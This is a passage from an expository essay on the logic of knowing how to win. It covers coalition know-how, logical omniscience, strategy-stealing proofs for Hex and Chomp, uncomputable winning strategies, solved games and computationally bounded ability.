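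The staff don't need to know that the plan will succeed, but the plan must still be uniform for them. "Produce independently if the market is good for smaller firms, and subcontract if it is an oligopoly" is useless to managers who can't recognise either. In a bad market, the experts can advise the company to wait for one period and then ask again. The company needs the second consultation only because it has no memory in the model. If it could remember having already waited, the experts could tell it at the start to wait for one period and then produce independently.

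Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Second-Order Know-How Strategies*, give a traffic example of the same separation. Car a is driving ahead of truck b towards a junction. Car d is about to drive through a stop sign and hit the truck. If the truck slows down, d hits it further forward. If only the truck speeds up, it runs into a. If a and b both speed up, nobody collides. But buildings hide d from a and b, so for all they know, d is closer to the junction. In that case speeding up would cause a crash, and the truck should slow down while a keeps its speed. Car c can see d, so c knows how a and b can avoid a collision, although a and b do not.

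Naumov and Tao call this second-order know-how and write it H_C^D φ, meaning that coalition C has distributed knowledge of how coalition D can achieve φ. When C and D are the same coalition, this is ordinary know-how. Once c passes on what it sees, a and b know how to avoid the collision themselves.

A strategy in this logic is one unconditional action for each agent. By this standard, robot b doesn't know how the team can win when a has the queen and b has the ace. It can't order a to keep its card, because a might have the king. Jamroga and Ågotnes count b as knowing a winning plan because their strategies let b give a rule for a to apply to its own card. The stricter standard would be right if c could send only an order such as "speed up", and the looser one if c could send a set of instructions.

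### Testing the rules for know-how

Coalitions with equal power can differ in what they know how to do. In an example from Naumov and Tao, three agents each vote left or right and the majority decides, so any two of them can control the outcome. In the actual state, a majority for right leads to the goal. Agents a and b can't tell this state from one where left leads to the goal, so between them they know that they can reach the goal but not how. Agents b and c can't tell the actual state from a different one, where right also leads to the goal, so they know how to reach it, by both voting right.

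If c joins a and b, the three can work out which state they are in by pooling their information, so they know how as well. In general, if a coalition knows how to achieve something, so does any larger coalition that includes it, because know-how here depends on distributed knowledge and new members can only add information. With mutual or common knowledge, a coalition can lose its know-how when a member joins. In the robots' deal where a holds the queen and b holds the ace, b alone knows a winning plan, but the two robots don't mutually know one.

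The 2018 logic includes these three principles:

- *Cooperation.* If one coalition knows how some agents can ensure that φ leads to ψ, and another knows how other agents can ensure φ, then the two coalitions together know how all those agents can ensure ψ.
- *Strategic introspection.* If a coalition knows how some agents can achieve a goal, it knows that it knows how.
- *Knowledge of unavoidability.* If coalition A knows that coalition B knows that something will happen whatever anyone does, then A also knows that it will happen.

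For the first principle, suppose that one observer at the junction knows that d will miss the truck if the truck speeds up. Another knows that if a speeds up, there will be no collision as long as d misses the truck. Together they know how a and the truck can avoid any collision, which is for both to speed up. The two sets of acting agents must not overlap, or one agent might need to do two incompatible things at once. Someone standing at a door may know how to ensure that it is open and how to ensure that it is shut, but can't do both at once.

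Strategic introspection is true of car c. Speeding up works in every state that c can't rule out, and the set of states it can't rule out is the same in each of them. So c knows how in all of them, and therefore knows that it knows how. By similar reasoning, a coalition that doesn't know how always knows that it doesn't. The principle follows from the idealised definition of knowledge, but real people can be wrong about whether they know how, for example if they are sure they remember a combination but have mixed up two digits.

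The third principle doesn't extend to outcomes that depend on what somebody does. If a and b learn by radio that c has found a way for them to avoid a collision, they know that c knows how, but they don't know how themselves. They would need c to tell them what to do. When something will happen whatever anyone does, there is no strategy to identify, so anyone who knows that c knows it will happen also knows it will happen.

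These logics of coalition know-how cover goals that take one step. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang 2025) extends the idea to plans with several steps. It builds a group's strategies out of actions that its subgroups can perform together, and assumes that a group can accomplish more than its members can by acting individually. For example, to carry a piano upstairs, two people may have to lift it together, and no combination of one-person actions would replace that step.

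### Knowing the other players' strategies

A team member may also need to know what strategy the others are following. According to *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies* (Belardinelli et al., 2021), most earlier work assumed that agents know either none or all of each other's strategies. The paper's logic specifies whose strategies each agent knows. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) also covers whether an agent knows that another agent knows a strategy, and so on.

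The paper's main example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team has to play cards in order, starting with 1, and can give only a few hints. Player a sees that b has a 1 and that c, who plays after b, has a 2. Telling c about the 2 is better than telling b about the 1, because one hint can then lead to two correct cards instead of one. If b concludes that a would give c this hint only if b had a 1, b will play the 1 and c can then play the 2.

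Suppose a's strategy is to give c the hint if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that b has no 1. If b knows this strategy and sees a give c the hint, b can infer that b has a 1. If b doesn't know the strategy, b learns nothing about b's own cards from the hint, because a might have given it to c even if b had no 1.

To choose this hint safely, player a must know that b knows the strategy. Otherwise, as far as a can tell, b might learn nothing from the hint and not play the 1. If b does know the strategy, the hint would still work, but a couldn't know that in advance.

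Sometimes no finite number of such levels is enough. In the paper's version of the consensus problem, two agents start with the values 0 and 1, tell each other these values, and have to agree on one. Agreement means that the chosen value is common knowledge. Agent a picks the smaller value but doesn't announce its choice.

If b doesn't know that a's strategy is to pick the smaller value, b doesn't know that the result is 0. If b does know the strategy but a doesn't know that b knows it, then a doesn't know that b knows the result. The same holds at each further level, and the paper proves that the result is common knowledge exactly when a's strategy is. The agents could make the strategy common knowledge by agreeing in advance, in each other's presence, that a will always pick the smaller value.

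## Recognising when the information is complete but the winning move cannot be computed

In every problem so far, the agent lacked a fact, such as a code, a diagnosis or another player's card. Chess players have all such facts, because they can see the whole board and know the rules, but neither player knows a strategy that guarantees the best result their side can force.

The formal test for *de re* knowledge does not detect this. Under perfect information, the actual state is the only one the agent can't rule out, so putting K in front of a statement makes no difference to whether it is true:

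- K ∃s win(s) is true exactly when ∃s win(s) is true.
- ∃s K win(s) is true exactly when ∃s win(s) is true.

When a player has complete information, a table like the one for the safe has only one column, so any plan that wins in that column passes the test of winning in every column. Suppose White can force checkmate in forty moves from some position. By this test, a beginner who knows the rules and can see the board knows how to force it, even if they can't work out the moves.

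### Logical omniscience

The cause is the idealisation of logical omniscience, which assumes that an agent draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows. The rules of chess and the position on the board settle which strategies win, so an agent that knows both would also know the winning strategies. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Hintikka with identifying the problem in 1962 and points out that people and computers can do only a limited amount of reasoning. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that he can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win.

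The problem is especially awkward for the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who identifies the content of a statement with the set of possible worlds where it is true. Mathematical truths are true in every world, so on his view they all have the same content. In *Inquiry* (1984), he suggested that people who seem to be ignorant of mathematics are really ignorant about language. On this account, a player who wonders whether White has a forced win doesn't know whether the words "White has a forced win" express a truth. But the answer follows from the rules and the meanings of the words, which the player knows. An agent that knew all the consequences of its knowledge would know the answer, so the same problem arises.

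Another idea is that people know whatever they could readily say if someone asked them. Aaronson discusses an objection by Stalnaker himself. If someone asks you whether 43 × 37 = 1591, you can probably work out that it does, but you will probably find it much harder to give the prime factors of 1591. Yet Stalnaker says the two answers have the same content, "even on a very fine-grained notion of content". It is then unclear whether you know the prime factors. A chess player may likewise be able to confirm that a move forces mate when somebody suggests it but unable to find the move. The harder question is the relevant one for judging ability, because nobody suggests moves during a game.

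Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella compare four ways of modelling agents that are not omniscient in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*:

- *Lists of sentences.* The agent knows the sentences on a list, which need not contain all their consequences.
- *Awareness.* The agent knows a statement if it is true in every state the agent considers possible and the agent is also aware of it.
- *Algorithmic knowledge.* The agent knows a statement if its own algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about it.
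- *Impossible worlds.* The agent may consider possible some worlds that logic rules out, such as one with the ordinary rules of chess where a losing move wins.

A list can classify any player correctly, but as Aaronson says of this kind of answer, it doesn't explain how or why people know things. The awareness approach suits a player who has never thought of sacrificing the queen, but not one who is considering the sacrifice and can't tell whether it works.

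Impossible worlds restore the second column of the table. Suppose the player can work out that either the queen sacrifice or a quiet rook move wins, but not which. We can represent this with two worlds, although the rules allow only one of them. Each world has a winning move, but no move wins in both, so the player has *de dicto* knowledge without *de re* knowledge. But to decide which impossible worlds to include, we already have to know what the player can work out.

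*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* describes hyperintensional theories as a natural solution. On these theories, two statements can differ in content even though they are true in exactly the same worlds, so a player can know the rules without knowing what follows from them. But Stalnaker's factoring example is meant to be a problem even for these theories, because the difference in that example seems to lie in the question rather than in the content of the answer.

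One can also limit how deeply the agent reasons, as if a chess player could look only two or three moves ahead. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, study how hard it is to compute what such an agent believes. If the depth is fixed, the problem is tractable. If the depth is part of the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. A depth limit puts a sharp boundary between what the agent knows and what it doesn't, whereas Aaronson sees no sharp boundary between what people know right away and what they could know after a lot of thought.

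### Zermelo's theorem

Unlike the code of a safe, perfect play in chess is something a player could in principle work out just by thinking. This follows from a theorem that mathematicians trace to a 1913 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. In its modern form, it says that in any finite game with two players, perfect information and no chance, exactly one of these statements is true:

- The first player has a winning strategy.
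- The second player has a winning strategy.
- Both players have a strategy that guarantees at least a draw.

The proof labels every position with the result of perfect play, starting from the end:

1. Label each finished position with its result.
2. Find a position where every legal move leads to a labelled position. Give it the best of those labels for the player whose turn it is.
3. Repeat until the starting position has a label.

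A player who always moves to a position with the best available label will get at least the result that labels the starting position. The labelling reaches the starting position because the game is finite. Chess is finite because the rules declare a draw after a long enough run of moves without a capture or pawn move.

The proof contains a method for finding the strategy, so the only obstacle in chess is the amount of computation. But someone who has only read the proof doesn't know which of the three statements is true of chess. For all they know, there is no winning strategy, so they lack even *de dicto* knowledge of one.

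### Proving that the first player wins without finding a move

In some games, a short argument shows who wins but gives no useful way of finding the winning moves. Hex is the best-known example. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of n × n hexagons. Each player owns two opposite sides and wins by joining them with a chain of their own stones.

*A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) states the two facts that the argument needs. Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone of your own colour never hurts you. John Nash, who invented the game independently of Piet Hein, used them to prove that the first player has a winning strategy. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, sketch his proof, which in full runs as follows:

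1. Hex is finite and has no draws, so by Zermelo's theorem one of the players has a winning strategy.
2. Suppose it is the second player, and call the strategy T.
3. The first player puts a stone anywhere, ignores it, and from then on plays as if they were the second player, using T. (The board is symmetrical, so T works for either colour.) If T ever tells them to play where they already have the spare stone, they put a stone somewhere else, and that becomes the new spare.
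4. The spare stone can't hurt, so the first player wins.
5. The two players can't both have a winning strategy, so T doesn't exist. By step 1, the first player has a winning strategy.

The first player cannot follow this strategy-stealing argument as a set of instructions, because it depends on T, a strategy that does not exist. In particular, "put a stone anywhere" is bad advice, because some openings lose. On a 2 × 2 board, a stone at either blunt corner of the rhombus wins. It touches one of the player's sides and is next to both cells on the opposite side, and the opponent can take only one of them. A stone at a sharp corner loses, because the opponent can then win from one of the blunt corners. Larger boards also have both winning and losing openings. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) reports that on an 8 × 8 board a1 and b2 lose, while c3 and d4 win.

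Step 5 establishes that a winning move exists without identifying it. The strategy-stealing argument shows only that the second player can't force a win. Zermelo's theorem then implies that the first player can, even though no one has labelled any position as won or lost.

Small boards have winning strategies that are easy to state. On a 3 × 3 board, the first player takes the centre. Either of two free cells would now connect the centre to one of the player's sides, and either of another two would connect it to the other side. If the opponent takes a cell from either pair, the first player takes the other cell in that pair. Anyone who understands these instructions knows a winning strategy *de re*.

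### Chomp

The game of Chomp starts with a rectangular chocolate bar that has poison in one corner square. Players take turns choosing a square, and eat it along with all the remaining squares that are at least as far from the poison in both directions. Whoever eats the poison loses. On any bar with more than one square, the first player can force a win:

1. Suppose the first player eats only the square in the corner opposite the poison. If this wins, the first player has a winning strategy.
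2. If it doesn't, the second player has a winning reply, which is to choose some square x.
3. Choosing x always removes the opposite corner too. So the bar now looks exactly as it would if the first player had chosen x to begin with.
4. The first player can therefore win by choosing x on the first move.

This proof shows that the winning move is either the corner or x, but not which of the two wins or where x is. Bodwin and Grossman compare the argument to the formula "X or not X", which is true whatever X is.

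For some bars, one can do better. If the bar has two rows, the winning first move is to eat only the corner opposite the poison. The row without the poison is then one square shorter than the row with it, and the first player can restore this pattern after every reply:

- If the opponent shortens the poisoned row, the move also cuts the other row to the same length. The first player eats the last square of the row without the poison.
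- If the opponent shortens only the row without the poison, the first player shortens the poisoned row until it is one square longer.

If the bar is square, the first player can choose the square diagonally next to the poison. This leaves two arms of equal length that meet at the poison. Whenever the opponent eats from one arm, the first player eats the same amount from the other, until the opponent is left with only the poison.

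The two solutions fall under different halves of the proof. On a two-row bar, eating only the corner opposite the poison wins. On a square bar with at least three rows, that move loses because the opponent can reply with x, the square diagonally next to the poison. The proof also holds for any other bar, but it doesn't help a player choose a move, so the player has to find another pattern or search through the possible games.

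### How hard it can be to find the winning move

A winning move can be hard to find even when everybody knows one exists. Bodwin and Grossman first give an artificial example. They start with any game without draws and add an opening move in which the first player chooses which side to play. The first player then has a winning strategy, because one of the two sides must have one. But finding it requires working out which side that is, which can be arbitrarily hard.

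They then prove that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard in two more natural classes of games. One consists of games like Chomp. The players take turns removing an element and all lesser elements from a partially ordered set, and a player who can't move loses. The set must have one element below all the others, like the corner opposite the poison in Chomp, which guarantees that the first player wins.

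The proof for this class adds a new element m below everything else in any game of this type, whether or not the game already has such a lowest element. If the first player removes only m, the opponent has to move first in the original game. Removing m therefore wins exactly when the player who moves first in the original game loses, and in that case it is the only winning move. A program that finds winning moves could therefore be used to determine who wins the original game, which Daniel Grier had already shown to be a PSPACE-complete problem.

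The other class consists of games like Hex, where players take turns claiming cells and the first to complete a winning set wins. The winning sets must be the same for both players, up to symmetry. Bodwin and Grossman start from Stefan Reisch's 1981 theorem that it is PSPACE-complete to decide who wins from a partly filled Hex board. That theorem alone doesn't show that a winning strategy from the empty board is hard to compute, because partly filled boards are usually not symmetrical and a skilled player might win from the empty board without ever reaching a hard position.

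So they build a symmetrical game around a hard position. Let Q be a partly filled Hex board with Red to move. Their first attempt adds two tokens, r and b. Whoever takes r plays Red on Q, whoever takes b plays Blue, and anyone who gets both tokens wins immediately. The first player's best choice of token is meant to show which colour wins Q. This fails if Q is a position where whoever moves next wins. Once each player has a token, it is the first player's turn again, so the first player can win with either token and the choice doesn't show which colour wins Q.

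Using two copies of Q solves this. A player now wins by getting

- r and a Red win on at least one of the boards,
- b and a Blue win on both boards, or
- both tokens.

There are still no draws, so the first player has a winning strategy. What it is depends on Q:

- *Blue wins Q, although Red moves first.* The first player should take b. The second player has to take r, to stop the first from getting both tokens. The first player makes any move, then answers every move on the same board with Blue's winning strategy, and wins on both boards. Any other first move loses, because the second player can take b and do the same.
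- *Red wins Q.* Taking b loses. The second player takes r, and the first player has to move on one of the boards. The second player then ignores that board, moves first on the other one, and wins there as Red.

Taking b is therefore a winning first move exactly when Blue wins Q. A fast program for finding winning moves would let us judge Hex positions quickly, and so quickly solve every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

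These results are about whole classes of games, and they don't prove that finding a winning first move is hard on an empty Hex board or a full bar of Chomp. Bodwin and Grossman explain that the usual kind of hardness proof is out of reach for these starting positions because the size of the board is the only input, and that such a proof would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. They also leave open whether a reasonably small circuit could play Hex perfectly, even if nobody could feasibly find it.

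### A winning strategy that no program can carry out

A computer could find the winning move in any of these games, given enough time. In 1957, the computer scientist Michael Rabin described a game with only three moves where no amount of time is enough. In a review, Suppes (1958) called the result "intuitively surprising".

The game uses a function g from whole numbers to whole numbers that a program can compute. Both players know the program.

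1. Player I picks a number i.
2. Player II sees i and picks a number j.
3. Player I sees j and picks a number k. Player I wins if g(k) = i + j, and otherwise player II wins.

Let G be the set of all values g takes. Player II wins by picking j so that i + j is not in G, since then no k will work. If infinitely many numbers are outside G, such a j exists for every i, so player II has a winning strategy.

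Rabin chose g so that G is what logicians call a simple set:

- A program can list all the members of G.
- Infinitely many numbers are outside G.
- No program can list infinitely many numbers that are all outside G.

Emil Post had shown in 1944 that such sets exist. To build one, we assign the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on to all the programs that list numbers, and run them side by side. When program e first lists a number greater than 2e, we put that number in G. A program can carry out this procedure, so the first condition is met. At most n of the numbers from 0 to 2n can be in G, because only programs 0 to n − 1 can have put them there. That leaves infinitely many numbers outside G. Any program that lists infinitely many numbers eventually lists one that goes into G, so it can't list only numbers outside G.

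Suppose some program computes a winning strategy for player II, giving a reply f(i) to each i. Then i + f(i) is always outside G. Another program could list i + f(i) for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Because i + f(i) is at least as large as i, this program would list infinitely many different numbers outside G, which no program can do. So no program computes a winning strategy for player II. Player I has no winning strategy, computable or not.

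Any program that plays for player II loses for infinitely many values of i. If it lost for only finitely many, adding a table of the right replies for those values would make it always win.

The two kinds of knowledge also differ in this game when there is nothing left to observe. For any proof system that proves only truths and whose proofs a computer can check, a program can go through all the proofs and list every number proved to be outside G. By the third condition, this list is finite. If player I picks an i larger than everything on it, player II can prove that a winning reply exists but can't prove in this system that any particular reply wins.

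No program can always give player II a winning reply, but a random reply may still have a good chance. In Post's construction, at least about half of the numbers up to any large bound are outside G, so picking j at random from a long enough range wins at least about half the time. Replacing 2e with 1000e in the construction raises this to about 99.9%.

Rabin also showed that player I can eventually beat any fixed program. Suppose the players repeat the game and player II always uses the same computable strategy f. Player I tries i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, noting each sum i + j, and computes more values of g between rounds. Since f loses for some i, one of the sums eventually turns up as a value g(k). Player I can then win every round by picking that i and then that k. Player I doesn't need to see the program for f, but the method works only if player II keeps using it.

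Blass (1972), in *Complexity of winning strategies*, asked how far beyond computation such strategies can be. He considered games in which play can go on for ever, but the winner is always decided after finitely many moves and a program can recognise when that has happened. One of the players always has a hyperarithmetical winning strategy. Roughly, this means a computer could carry it out if it could look up which programs halt, or which programs with access to those answers halt, and so on up a very long hierarchy.

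But no level of this hierarchy is high enough for every game. In Blass's proof, the first player names a number n and the second has to say whether n belongs to some set A. The rules for the rest of the game ensure that a wrong answer loses against correct play. A winning strategy therefore has to include the correct answer for every n, and A can come from any level of the hierarchy.

In *Some undecidable determined games* (1982), J. P. Jones studied games defined by polynomials. In one of them, the players take turns choosing the whole numbers x₁ to x₅. The first player, who chooses x₁, x₃ and x₅, wins if

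(x₁ + x₂)² + 1 = (x₃ + 2)(x₅ + 2).

The second player can prevent this by choosing x₂ so that the left side is prime. This is always possible if there are infinitely many primes that are one more than a square, which mathematicians didn't know when Jones wrote. If there are only finitely many, the first player can win by making x₁ large enough. Like Dotty at her single door, the second player has a strategy that wins if any strategy does, which is to try x₂ = 0, 1, 2 and so on until reaching a prime, but may not know that a winning strategy exists.

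Sometimes no program can even determine who wins. Kummer (2006), in *The complexity of recursion theoretic games*, proved that some natural games that Alistair Lachlan introduced in 1970 are undecidable in this way, contrary to an earlier conjecture.

### Which games are solved

*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) sets out the three usual senses in which a game can be "solved". An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position. A weak solution also gives a strategy that guarantees this result against any opponent. A strong solution gives the best play from every position that can arise. Nash's proof is an ultra-weak solution of Hex and gives *de dicto* knowledge of a winning strategy, while *de re* knowledge requires at least a weak solution.

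The table shows how things stood in late 2026.

| Game | Result of perfect play | Is there an explicit strategy for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | first player wins | yes, from every position |
| Checkers | draw | yes, since 2007 |
| Othello (8 × 8) | draw | yes, since 2023 |
| Hex, up to 9 × 9 | first player wins | yes, and all winning openings are known |
| Hex, 10 × 10 | first player wins | yes, with four winning openings known |
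| Hex, 11 × 11 | first player wins | not from an empty board |
| Chess | unknown | no |

The figures for Hex boards up to 10 × 10 come from Fabiano and Hayward. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) confirms that explicit strategies are still known only for relatively small boards. For the 11 × 11 board, *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) gives a winning strategy for a player who may start with two stones, and describes an earlier one by Philip Henderson and Ryan Hayward.

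One can also know something about all the winning strategies for a game without knowing any of them. Casco and colleagues study the shortest winning chain that the first player can guarantee in Hex. They prove by hand that it is seven stones on the 5 × 5 board. They also cite a general bound by Walter Stromquist, which implies that every winning strategy on the 11 × 11 board will sometimes need a chain of at least 13 stones.

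A program can play better than any human without having a perfect strategy. *OLIVAW* (2021) reports that the best Othello programs were systematically beating people when nobody yet had a perfect strategy for the game. Takizawa (2023) later showed in *Othello is Solved* that perfect play leads to a draw, and produced software that always at least draws from the starting position. Chess programs are far better than any human player, but nobody knows whether White can force a win against them, because beating every existing opponent doesn't show that a program is safe against every possible one. Conversely, somebody who has learned Nash's proof knows which player should win on an 11 × 11 Hex board but may lose to any experienced player.

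*Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* (Gomez, 2026) reports a public argument in September 2026 about what solving chess would take. Musk predicted that chess would one day be "fully solved like checkers". Chess.com replied that there are about 40 orders of magnitude more possible chess games than atoms in the observable universe, and that solving chess would mean mapping all of those games. Musk answered that there are far fewer legal positions than atoms.

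Chess.com's reply overstates what is necessary. Zermelo's method labels positions, and many games pass through the same position. A weak solution needs only some of the positions, because it can ignore those that its strategy never allows. According to Takizawa, Othello has about 10⁵⁸ possible games and 10²⁸ possible positions. It is solved even though no computer could list either. Chess has many more positions than Othello, so this doesn't show that solving chess is feasible.

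Results about computational complexity don't settle the matter either. *Quoridor is PSPACE-Complete* (Drop, Rin and van der Velde, 2026) shows that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position is PSPACE-complete in Quoridor, a game where players race across a board and place walls to slow each other down. The paper lists similar hardness results for chess, checkers, Go and Othello. These results describe how the work grows as the board gets larger, so they don't rule out solving a game on a board of one fixed size, as has been done for checkers and Othello. The paper considers arbitrary positions and leaves open how hard it is to decide who wins from the starting position. In Hex, these two questions differ greatly in difficulty, because Nash's proof settles who wins from the empty board, while deciding who wins from a partly filled one is PSPACE-complete.

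A weak solution guarantees only the result of perfect play. If that result is a draw and the opponent blunders, the solution may miss the win and the game may still end in a draw. Takizawa therefore proposes an intermediate grade, a semi-strong solution, which gives the best move in every position that can arise when one player plays perfectly, whatever the other does. He computed one for 6 × 6 Othello by searching about 43 billion positions, compared with 1.3 billion for a weak solution.

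A program needs only about 97 million of those positions, or 0.23%, to play from this solution. The rest let others check that the moves are the best ones. Someone with only the 97 million can follow a perfect strategy, but to know that it is perfect they have to trust Takizawa or redo the much larger computation.

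## Judging ability by the computation an agent can carry out

Under the usual definition of knowledge, a beginner and a grandmaster who look at the same chess position both know the winning moves. To distinguish them, a definition of ability also has to take into account how each player works out a move.

### Knowing what an algorithm can work out

In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi divide an agent's state into an algorithm and the data the agent has observed. The algorithm takes the data and a statement φ, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". If it returns "Yes", the agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written K_alg φ. "No" means the agent doesn't know φ, not that φ is false. "?" means the agent can't work out whether it knows φ.

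Blackjack players can differ in both their data and their algorithms. A novice looks at the cards on the table and applies a simple rule. A card counter also remembers the cards from earlier rounds and uses them to calculate better. Two people who receive the same encrypted message can have the same data but different algorithms. The coded text determines the original message, so both know the message in the ordinary sense of K. Only the person with the secret key can decode it quickly, so only that person knows it algorithmically.

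An algorithm may answer "Yes" when K φ is false, and then K_alg φ expresses only a belief. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it answers "Yes" only when K φ is true and "No" only when K φ is false. Soundness alone doesn't make an algorithm very useful, since one that always answers "?" is sound.

To be able to win, an agent must have an algorithm that can produce a winning strategy as well as recognise one. The obvious definition of ability, ∃s K_alg win(s), requires only that the algorithm recognise one. In Stalnaker's example, someone who can confirm that 43 and 37 are the factors of 1591 may be unable to find them. If the agent has only a few options, it can check them all. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, so a player who could quickly judge any move could also find the best one. Whole strategies are far too numerous to check this way.

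### Strategies short enough to use

Some strategies are too complicated to follow even when somebody supplies them. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, in *Natural Strategic Ability* (2019), point out that "the customer can get a ticket" is true of a ticket machine in ATL even if the simplest way to get a ticket takes millions of instructions. In their logic, NatATL, a strategy is a list of rules, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. The size of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, not counting brackets. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^{≤k} φ means that group A has a strategy of size at most k that makes φ true whatever the others do.

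Their example of a ticket machine has 11 states, and pressing a button at the wrong time can lead to an error. An ordinary strategy would list an action for every state, but these five rules are enough:

1. If you have paid, wait.
2. If you have the ticket, wait.
3. If there is an error, wait.
4. If you have selected a ticket, pay.
5. Otherwise, select a ticket.

Each condition takes one symbol, so the strategy has size 5, and no strategy of size 4 works. Jamroga and colleagues suggest that game designers could use the smallest sufficient k as a difficulty level. The same number could also measure how well a voting system resists vote-buying, because most voters couldn't follow a complicated scheme for selling their vote. They cite psychological research in which people often found concepts harder when their shortest logical descriptions were longer. Size doesn't cover everything that makes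 a strategy hard to use, and *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (2025) adds a cost for the actions.

A short strategy can still be hard to find. At the two-code safe, the winning strategy that the robber can't identify has size 1. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), the search for a short enough strategy is the practical bottleneck in checking NatATL formulas. For a fixed k, the running time grows only moderately with the number of states, but a program may have to try an enormous number of candidate strategies.

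The choice of k is also arbitrary. Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, ask why a recipe for buying coffee should be simple enough with 10 symbols but too complex with 11.

### One program for a family of games

Dima and Jamroga avoid choosing a number by looking at how fast the work grows as a game gets bigger, as complexity theorists do. Time is linear if it grows in proportion to the size n, polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. Their definition of ability has three ingredients:

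- *A family of games.* This is an endless list of finite games with the same players and the same goal, such as one game for each size of board.
- *A general computational strategy.* This is a program that reads a description of the game and the agent's observations so far, and outputs the next action.
- *A time bound.* For example, the program's running time may have to be polynomial in the length of what it reads.

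An agent has the ability to reach the goal within the bound if some general computational strategy stays within that bound and wins every game in the family. A group needs one such strategy for each member.

Their example is a machine that makes n cups of espresso at once, for n people. Alice and Bob control the sugar in a roundabout way:

1. Alice makes the first half of n choices (rounded up), each time either requesting sugar or skipping. Bob makes the rest. Both can see all the choices so far.
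2. The machine counts the requests. If there are m of them, it computes F(m), the mth Fibonacci number. The Fibonacci numbers start with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, and each later one is the sum of the two before it: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on.
3. The machine writes F(m) in binary, with one digit for each cup, and puts sugar in the cups whose digit is 1.

Bob gets the last cup, so his coffee is sweet exactly when F(m) is odd. He can always make sure it is sweet. He skips until his last choice, then computes F(m), where m is the number of requests so far. If F(m) is odd, he skips again. If it is even, he requests sugar, which raises m by one and makes F(m) odd, because two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers are never both even.

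How long this takes depends on how Bob computes F(m). The obvious method is to find F(50) by first finding F(49) and F(48), and to find each of those in the same way. This repeats the same sums, so it takes exponential time, about 20 billion additions for F(50). If Bob writes down each Fibonacci number the first time he gets it, he needs only 49 additions, and the time is linear. Dima and Jamroga mention a still faster method, whose number of steps grows with the logarithm of n. Bob could also avoid computing Fibonacci numbers altogether, because F(m) is even exactly when m is a multiple of 3.

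The game and the goal stay the same, and only the program changes. So an exponential-time program doesn't show that the agent lacks the ability to win in linear time. To show that, one would have to prove that no linear-time program wins the game.

The program also has to win every game in the family. Alice and Bob can't guarantee that they will both get sugar, because on the two-cup machine Alice's digit is always 0. On the seven-cup machine they can, by requesting sugar every time, since F(7) = 13 is 0001101 in binary and they have the fourth and seventh cups. (Dima and Jamroga say instead that Alice's digit is always 0 on large machines. This appears to be a slip, because the Fibonacci numbers grow fast enough to reach her digit.)

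### The satisfiability game

Dima and Jamroga also describe a family of games that probably has no fast winning program. Each game starts from a logical formula such as

(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃).

The parts in brackets are called clauses. A formula is satisfiable if one can make all its clauses true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. Two players, the refuter and the verifier, play as follows:

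1. The refuter secretly picks a clause.
2. The verifier goes through x₁, x₂ and x₃ in order and declares each one true or false.
3. The verifier wins as soon as one of these declarations makes the chosen clause true, and loses if none does.

The verifier sees which variable is next but not which clause the refuter picked, so a uniform strategy is a list with one value for each variable. This formula has eight such lists, and the table shows four of them.

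| The verifier's list | Refuter picked (x₁ or not x₂) | Refuter picked (not x₁ or x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| All true | wins at x₁ | wins at x₃ |
| All false | wins at x₂ | wins at x₁ |
| x₁ and x₂ true, x₃ false | wins at x₁ | loses |
| x₁ false, x₂ and x₃ true | loses | wins at x₁ |

A list wins in both columns exactly when it makes both clauses true, so the verifier has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is satisfiable. When it is, the verifier also knows a winning strategy *de re* under the idealised definition of knowledge, because a single list wins in every column. With three variables, the verifier can easily find such a list by trying all eight. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ lists, too many to try in practice, although any one of them can be checked quickly.

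The P versus NP problem concerns this difference between finding and checking. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a program can recognise a solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. Satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

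Now take the family of all the winnable games of this kind, one for each satisfiable formula. A program that tries every list wins them all in exponential time. Suppose that some program S won them all in polynomial time. We could then use S to test any formula, satisfiable or not:

1. Write down the game for the formula.
2. Let S play the game once against each clause that the refuter might pick. If S takes longer than its time bound allows, stop it and count the game as lost.
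3. If S wins every time, the values it declared make the formula true. If S ever loses, the formula is not satisfiable, because S wins every winnable game.

There is one play for each clause and at most one move for each variable, so the whole test takes polynomial time, which would give P = NP. So unless P = NP, the verifier has the ability to win these games in exponential time but not in polynomial time.

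Dima and Jamroga require programs to halt on every input, including games outside the family, instead of using a timer. They suspect that their results don't depend on this requirement. The timer in step 2 supports this suspicion, because it stops any program that would otherwise run forever on an unsatisfiable formula.

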